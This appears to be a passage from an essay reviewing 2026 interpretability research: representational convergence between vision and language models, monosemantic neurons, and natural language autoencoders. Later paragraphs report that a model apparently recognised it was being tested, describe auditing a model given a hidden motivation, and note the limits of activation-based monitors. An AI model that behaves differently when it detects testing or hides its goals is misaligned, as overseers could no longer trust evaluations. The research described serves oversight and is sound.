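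One study compared vision models with language models using 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, it found the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. It then found the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to that picture's caption, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. More capable language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the score only reached 0.16. Full agreement would be 1, and unrelated models would score about 0.01.

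Later tests narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs to see what unrelated representations would score. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 on overlap between nearest neighbours. So the models increasingly agreed on which items are close together, but there was little evidence that their overall arrangements converged.

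Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the neighbour test with more data. A vision model and a language model scored 0.135 with 1,024 items to choose from, but only 0.008 with 15 million. Given a picture of a car, the vision model now found cars in the same pose, while the language model found captions about the same make. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the detail differently. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the fall to scale, since finding the same ten neighbours among millions is a much stricter test. That is a fair point about the size of the drop, but a full translation would still need a match at the finer scale.

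The newest results are more favourable. Koepke and colleagues had found that the link between agreement and capability weakened for recent language models, but *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) tested 21 language models and found that the link persists if the captions are clean and informative enough. The correlation between agreement and scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.66 with long captions written by people, and 0.59 after a language model shortened the captions to about a tenth of their length. Agreement was above 0.3 for the best pairs of vision and language models, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also found agreement beyond immediate neighbours, though much less in exact distances.

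Similar representations don't guarantee similar reasoning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they agreed mostly in how they processed their input, and much less in how they used it to reach an answer. Untrained networks were more alike (a similarity score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity comes from their common design.

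For a prohibition, agreement on broad categories would probably be enough to recognise a wound-back odometer as deception. It might not be enough to recognise a true but misleading remark about a gearbox, which differs from an honest one only in detail. Much of the evidence also comes from pictures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a threat that nobody has carried out would be about as hard to photograph.

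### Neurons and explanations in words

Researchers can also look for human concepts inside a single network. For years, many thought individual neurons were useless for this, because one neuron often responded to several unrelated things. For example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks with too few neurons pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

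In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% aren't yet understood. Many odd combinations arise as a neuron's job grows during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

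*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. The paper also finds that facts are spread over many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts.

Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay amounts to little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Larger models also take more work to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each word or word fragment to keep its predictions almost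 unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%, but that was about twenty times as many neurons.

Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron that detects one thing needn't represent a human concept. On his account, the neuron for cats and cars was detecting a V shape that both share. People can understand that category once someone points it out, but they have no word for it and no rules about it. A model could likewise have a clear variable that covers some deceptions, some jokes and some honest sales talk. Developers who found it would know more about the model, but they would still have to decide how the rule against deception applied to it.

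Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method that translates a language model's internal activity directly into sentences, using two further copies of the model. One copy turns a pattern of activity into a written explanation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction. On 26% of the problems in a common coding benchmark, the explanations suggested that Claude knew it was being tested.

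In another test, researchers gave a model a hidden motivation and asked an automated auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other tools for studying the model's internals. The explanations sometimes include invented details, such as a white jacket the text never mentioned. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them by other methods.

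An accurate round trip also doesn't prove that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nothing in the training explicitly rewards explanations for being faithful or understandable. The two copies could in principle come to use "believes" for some other state and still reconstruct the activity well. Tests on known facts make this unlikely for ordinary words, but they help less with a concept that has no close human equivalent.

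In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Translating network activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. These tools are also becoming more necessary, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

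### Models that predict better than people

Today's language models learned from text that people wrote, so it isn't surprising that they have many human concepts. A system that learned mainly from its own experiments might have fewer. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also think systems built for one narrow purpose may not converge at all. Evidence from current models therefore can't settle what concepts a superhuman model would have.

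Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't close this gap, because it assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about the observations. A superhuman model would predict many things better than people, and the theorem doesn't apply to those. It could still apply where people already predict well, such as whether Ruth will say the gearbox is sound and whether she will drive the car to Spain. If each of those observations reveals her belief, a superhuman model that explains the connection between them must contain the belief in some form, but the developers would still have to find it.
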